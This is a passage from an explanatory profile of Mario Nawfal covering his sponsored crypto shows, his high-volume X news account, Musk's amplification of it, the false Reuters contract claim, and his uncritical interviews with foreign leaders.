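The size of the audience matters commercially because Nawfal sells access to it. Protos reports that he once claimed to charge over $20,000 for a crypto sponsorship on The Roundtable Show or Crypto Town Hall. One sponsor a day at $20,000 would bring in $7.3 million a year, but this is only an illustration, because nobody has published how many sponsorships he sells.

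A token's price can also fall during a show, even one its project has paid for. Nawfal told Cointelegraph about a paid appearance in June 2024 during which influencers who held the project's token sold it, and the Space turned into an investigation of the crash with analysts on the panel. He said his company had taken its fee in the same token, had not sold, and so made nothing. In an earlier Space, which he said was unsponsored, the team behind a project called SatoshiVM answered technical questions badly, and its token fell by 70 to 75% while he watched the chart. These stories count in his favour to some extent, since a host who was only advertising would have cut the questions short. But he said in the same interview that his media channels help projects "keep a healthy token price", and that business gives him a reason to prefer gentle questions.

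In 2025 Nawfal told NPR that he took no sponsorship for political shows and that his company would "only accept sponsorships for the crypto and AI shows". The Roundtable Show has covered both crypto and politics, so the company would have to apply this rule to it episode by episode.

Nawfal described his unsponsored interviews with presidents and prime ministers as the "top of the funnel", because they draw in people who may later listen to the financial show or the AI show. He said those shows had brought deals to his business, but would not give numbers. The media arm is part of the wider services that IBC sells to start-ups, and clients can choose among guest appearances, sponsorships and joint content. A crypto company that buys a place is therefore paying partly for an audience that came for the politics. Nawfal indirectly earns more when the political coverage draws a bigger crowd,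 though this does not mean that sponsors influence that coverage.

The AI shows are the least documented part of the operation. Nawfal did not tell NPR who their guests or sponsors were, or how often they run. He spoke briefly about AI in the 2024 interview with Cointelegraph, saying that he thinks trust becomes more valuable as AI advances, and that AI will worsen censorship and the centralisation of power. His company also describes itself as the largest incubator in "crypto and AI", so listeners to the AI shows, like listeners to the crypto shows, have to find out whether the guest is a client.

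## The news account, Musk's attention and interviews with leaders

In 2025 Nawfal told NPR that a team working around the clock wrote over 100 posts a day for his account, @MarioNawfal. The account had 2.2 million followers at the time. By autumn 2026 it had 3,978,767, according to *Get live statistics and analysis of Mario Nawfal's profile on X / Twitter* by the third-party tracker SuperX. That was more than four times as many as it had after the Wagner mutiny.

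SuperX also records 279,621 posts, including replies and reposts. Even if all of them came after the FTX broadcasts of November 2022, the average would be about 190 a day, so Nawfal's figure is believable.

### How the team writes the news

Most of the posts condense other people's reporting. NPR found that the account often named its source, from the BBC and The Guardian to Fox News and public radio stations, but did not link to the story. X ranks posts with links lower, so fewer people see them, and Nawfal has openly said he omits links for that reason. When researchers criticised the practice in 2023, he called this "a fair piece of criticism" in Gizmodo's *Meet the 'New Elites' Who Control Twitter's Israel-Hamas News* and said he would experiment with putting links in the comments.

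Without a link, readers must trust the summary or find the original themselves. One post cited CNN and NPR for the claim that some federal workers "don't want to work without remote perks and desk naps". NPR checked both organisations' coverage of Trump's return-to-office order and found no mention of remote perks or naps. Nawfal could not recall the post, but said the naps were "pretty obvious to be humorous" and harmless. He said his team had moved from a bland style to a more tongue-in-cheek one, which was improving retention. Most readers probably saw the joke, but they could not tell from the post that it came from Nawfal's team and not from CNN.

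Nawfal has given two different accounts of how his team checks its posts. In 2023 he told Gizmodo that all his posts had a source, and that the team kept a list of outlets, repeating some immediately and verifying others first. In 2025 he told NPR that vetting posts for accuracy was not his team's job. "How the hell can I know?" he said of reports about tunnels under a hospital. He argued that even a reporter on the ground probably couldn't find out, so the answer was to see what both sides were saying.

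The two accounts are consistent if the team judges outlets rather than individual claims. Nawfal also has a point about Gaza, since Israel has mostly barred reporters from entering. But many claims are far easier to check than one about a tunnel, and publishing both sides helps only readers who see both posts.

### The University of Washington study

The most careful measurement of the account's reach comes from the first days of the Gaza war. Researchers at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, led by Mike Caulfield, searched X for posts from 7 to 10 October 2023 that contained words such as "Gaza", "Israel" and "Hamas" and had at least 500 likes. They added up each account's views and took the ten with the most. They then removed Musk and the US president because neither mainly posts news, and AlertaNews24 because it posts in Spanish.

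Nawfal came second among the remaining seven, which the researchers called the "new elites". Dawn lists the others as Visegrád 24, OSINTdefender, The Spectator Index, War Monitor, Collin Rugg and Censored Men. The researchers compared the seven with six news accounts: two from CNN, two from the BBC, one from The New York Times and one from Reuters. Those six had 298.1 million followers in total. The counts below, but not the ratios, come from CTech's *X factor*.

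| | Seven "new elites" | Six news accounts | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts | 1,834 | 298 | 6.2 |
| Total views | 1.6 billion | 112 million | 14.3 |
| Average views per post | 872,000 | 376,000 | 2.3 |

The seven accounts got 14 times the views mainly because they had six times as many posts in the count. Their posts averaged a little over twice as many views each.

Visegrád 24 had 372 million views and Censored Men, in seventh place, had 98 million, which leaves about 1.13 billion for the five accounts ranked between them. Nawfal had the most views of those five, so his own total must have been between about 226 million and 372 million, at least twice that of the six news accounts combined.

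The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the researchers chose the seven for having the most views and the six for having the most followers. We can learn little from it about how an ordinary independent account does against an ordinary newspaper. The threshold of 500 likes may also have excluded many posts by news organisations, though probably not enough to matter. To close the gap, the six accounts would have needed nearly 15,000 excluded posts with 100,000 views each in those few days.

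X counts a view when it displays a post to someone, whether or not that person reads or believes it. The study did not measure how many of the posts were true. Caulfield said the issue was what the news environment looks like, though misinformation could be part of it. The researchers criticised the accounts as a group for emotionally charged language, a stream of violent images and a lack of sources, though Nawfal and War Monitor, unlike the others, did say where they got their news.

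The study also can't explain why these accounts did so well. Musk had replied to six of the seven and was a paying subscriber to four, including Nawfal's. But The Spectator Index, the only one he had not replied to, came fourth. Posting constantly, leaving out links and publishing reports before anyone had verified them could all have helped. Separating these possible causes would take data that X no longer gives researchers for free.

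Nawfal told Gizmodo that the algorithm simply "represents what people want to read". Caulfield doubted that users had wanted this when they signed up, since so many more of them followed the traditional outlets. Caulfield is relying on follower counts, and Nawfal on views and likes. A user may have followed CNN with one click years ago, while views and likes reflect what people do now, but only with the posts X chooses to show them. Neither measure shows what people would read if X stopped holding back posts with links.

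### Musk's attention

NPR counted more than 1,200 times that Musk reposted or replied to Nawfal's account between August 2024 and early April 2025. That is about five times a day, far more than for the other popular accounts he engages with. Posts that Musk interacts with often reach at least a million views. If Nawfal's team posted 100 times a day, Musk would have reposted or replied to no more than about one in twenty of its posts.

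About half of the posts Musk chose were about him, his companies or his work at the White House. Nawfal's team may have written about Musk to attract his attention, or Musk may have picked the posts about himself from a much broader range. NPR does not report what share of all Nawfal's posts were about Musk, which one would need to know to tell which explanation is right. Nawfal said that Musk "reposts the content he agrees with" and that there was nothing between them beyond this public communication. He later told NPR that he had no comment on his communications with Musk.

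Musk's choice of accounts to interact with followed a pattern even before the site became X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares 217 accounts he interacted with in that period with 217 randomly selected accounts he did not. The accounts he interacted with were significantly more "agitating", by about 0.4 standard deviations when calculated from the published test. This is a clear difference, but the two groups still overlap considerably. He also interacted with right-leaning accounts more than chance would predict. These findings make it less likely that Nawfal's success with Musk was luck, although group averages cannot establish this for a single account.

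NPR's count stops in April 2025, when Musk was still advising Trump, so it is weak evidence of Musk's relationship with Nawfal in 2026. Nawfal's account has gained about 1.8 million followers since then. Its growth clearly did not depend on Musk staying in the White House, but his reposts may well have continued to help.

### The false claim about Reuters

On the evening of 12 February 2025, Musk was unhappy with a Reuters article about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation he led. He wondered on X how much money Reuters was getting from the government, and added, "Let's find out." Nawfal replied with a contract about an hour later, according to The Daily Beast's *Reuters Is Musk and Trump's Latest Target*. NPR says he was repeating a false claim from a week-old post.

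*U.S. Government Did NOT Pay Reuters For 'Large Scale Social Deception'* (Payne, 2025) reproduced the post that Musk amplified. The post said that the Defense Department had paid Reuters $9 million for a "social engineering" programme and credited DOGE with the discovery. It cited another X user and USAspending, a public website of government payments. It did mention that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, "claims it was for cyber defense".

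Musk reposted Nawfal within minutes. He wrote that the government had paid Reuters millions for "large scale social deception", and that this was "literally what it says on the purchase order". On Thursday morning Trump repeated the claim about "Radical Left Reuters" and demanded the money back. Li reported for Reuters that the Hungarian government and Russian state media also made the accusation.

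The contract was real, but the money went to Thomson Reuters Special Services, a separate company with the same parent as the news agency. The work was on defences against social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over money or information. Dale and Bertrand explain in *Musk, Trump deceive about a Trump-era Pentagon contract for 'social deception' defense* that DARPA wanted bots that would detect such attacks and draw out the attacker's identity. The contract ran from 2018, during Trump's first term, to 2022. Its title did include the words "large scale social deception", which DARPA's website did not explain.

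Musk made the claim worse by dropping the reference to cyber defence. Trump softened it slightly by saying that Reuters had received the money "to study" deception, and a White House official later cited that wording to argue that Trump had not accused Reuters of deceiving anyone. But the main error, naming the wrong recipient, was already in Nawfal's post, and could have been found in minutes by checking the public record that the post cited.

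Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told NPR that when Nawfal shares a story, there is a good chance that American policymakers are reading it and acting on it. The Reuters case is better evidence that they read his posts than that they act on them. The claim reached the president in less than a day, but he is only known to have posted about it. Musk had also asked for something of the kind, and had called Reuters "the most deceptive news organization on earth" the previous March. The claim was already circulating on X, so another account would probably have brought it to him if Nawfal hadn't.

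### Nawfal's politics and "69 Minutes"

By then Nawfal no longer claimed to be neutral on American politics. "I used to be balanced on everything, and now I've taken a few stances," he told NPR. One was on free speech, and he had also become more critical of the Biden administration and more supportive of Trump's. He still described himself as "very, very objective" on geopolitics. During the 2024 campaign he interviewed several prominent conservatives who later held office under Trump, including Brendan Carr, Tulsi Gabbard and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

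In February 2025 Musk offered on X to fund a "hard-hitting show" called "69 Minutes". A month later Nawfal made a pilot, a current affairs discussion that aired on a Sunday at 4:20 pm, a nod to Musk's sense of humour. He said he was not asking Musk to pay for it, and that being well off makes a person harder to influence.

Nawfal gets an audience from Musk, which helps him win clients for IBC Group. Nawfal told NPR that he wanted to stay mostly exclusive to X out of "loyalty" for the support it had given him. In late February he posted an interview he had given to a Polish television station, with the caption "Elon Musk saved the world".

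### Interviews with leaders

Between Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and NPR's report that spring, Nawfal posted long interviews with the presidents of Belarus, Serbia, Kosovo and Rwanda, the prime minister of Slovakia and the Russian foreign minister. He remembered interviewing two former heads of state before Musk began his White House role, but could not recall interviewing any sitting ones.

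The interviews got only thousands of views on YouTube, so the audience there does not explain why the leaders agreed to them. Brooking thinks political figures see Nawfal as "a direct bridge to Elon Musk and the White House". Nawfal credits his influence on X and his approach, saying that other media would never represent Xi Jinping the way they represent the leader of France. The embassies of the five countries did not answer NPR's questions about how the interviews came about, so the leaders' reasons are partly guesswork. The timing supports Brooking's explanation, but Trump's return had also given several of these leaders something to say to Washington, whoever interviewed them.

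#### Lukashenko

Belarusian state media were quite open about Nawfal's appeal. On 27 February he interviewed Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994. In *Lukashenko gives interview to U.S. blogger Mario Nawfal* (2025), the state news agency BelTA noted that a number of media outlets call Nawfal Musk's protégé. It called him a "U.S. blogger" even though it also gave his citizenship as Australian. The agency added that many new Western outlets had been asking to interview Lukashenko, and took this as proof of great Western interest in his opinions. So the interview was useful to Lukashenko at home, regardless of whether it had an audience in Washington.

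Pozirk's *Łukašenka lectures Trump, casts himself as global player* reports that Lukashenko invited the American and Ukrainian leaders to Minsk for talks on ending the war. Novaya Gazeta Europe led with the same offer in *Lukashenko positions himself as honest broker and offers to host peace talks* (2025). According to NPR, he also repeated claims that justified Russia's invasion.

Nawfal then gave his impressions of the interview to a Belarusian television channel. According to BelTA's *U.S. blogger compares Lukashenko with Trump* (2025), he called Lukashenko "straightforward and precise", one of the few leaders who says what he thinks, and said Lukashenko had much in common with Trump in this respect. The president's office had introduced Nawfal, in *Interview with U.S. blogger Mario Nawfal*, as someone who considers himself objective and wants to build bridges between East and West. Nawfal's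 comments praised an authoritarian leader's candour to that leader's own media, which went beyond the politeness to a host that is part of getting interviews.

#### Lavrov

Andrew Napolitano, a former Fox personality, and Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst, joined Nawfal in interviewing the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov. The transcript in American Rhetoric's *Interview with Mario Nawfal, Andrew Napolitano, and Larry C. Johnson* (2025) opens with Nawfal asking whether America had fundamentally changed under Trump, as people in Moscow were telling him. Lavrov replied that it was "a return to normalcy". The opening question was reasonable, though easy. NPR reports that Lavrov later questioned whether a massacre that Russian forces had committed in Ukraine had happened.

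Semafor's *A blogger in Moscow* describes the three visitors as the kind of people Russia has long cultivated, "rejects from the American mainstream" who keep some of its credentials. This description fits Napolitano better than Nawfal, who is not American and came to news from crypto. Nawfal could instead offer Moscow a large account that Musk reposted almost daily.

#### Vučić and Osmani

The interviews with the presidents of Serbia and Kosovo come closest to Nawfal's idea of letting both sides speak. According to Kosovo Online's *Vucic*, Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia told him that Kosovo belongs to Serbia under a United Nations resolution, that NATO's bombing in 1999 was illegal, and that this "Kosovo precedent" contributed to the war in Ukraine. Vjosa Osmani of Kosovo spoke about how NATO and American aid had helped her country, and about Russia's history of breaking peace agreements. The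 two interviews are separate videos, so a viewer who watched only one would hear only one side of the disagreement.

Nawfal's interview with Vučić also covered awkward subjects. The chapter list Nawfal published with the video includes the protests against the government, the protesters' demands and corruption. But NPR found that Nawfal tends not to interrupt guests or push back on their answers, and that many of the guests repeated common Kremlin talking points.

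#### The "truth" titles

Nawfal's team promotes the interviews with short clips, one of them titled "Vucic Reveals Truth About Anti-Protestor Sonic Weapons". Protesters in Serbia had accused the authorities of using a sonic weapon against a rally. The Star's *Mystery sound at Serbia protest sparks sonic weapon allegations* (2025) reported that the authorities denied having such devices until the interior minister admitted that the police had bought some. The admission does not prove that anyone used them on the crowd, but it is a good reason not to label the president's version the truth. Other clips used the same label for Lukashenko, the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin, and Andrew Tate and his brother Tristan.

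When NPR asked about the titles, Nawfal said it was "not our place to say what is the truth" and promised to have them fixed. They were unchanged when NPR published its story. He had noticed the problem himself and raised it with the staff member responsible, who told him people click on a video when the title says "the truth".

#### Nawfal's answer to the criticism

Nawfal told NPR that he was preparing a series on Ukraine's view of the war, for which he had visited destroyed homes and toured Bucha, where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022. He did not claim that the series made up for failing to challenge the people in his other interviews. He accepted that his audience might believe a false statement if he lets it pass, and called pushing back a really important part of journalism and "an art that I'm for sure still trying to perfect". Because the interviews were recorded, his team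 could have corrected false claims afterwards with a caption or a line in the accompanying post, though confronting a president in person is difficult and experienced interviewers often fail at it.
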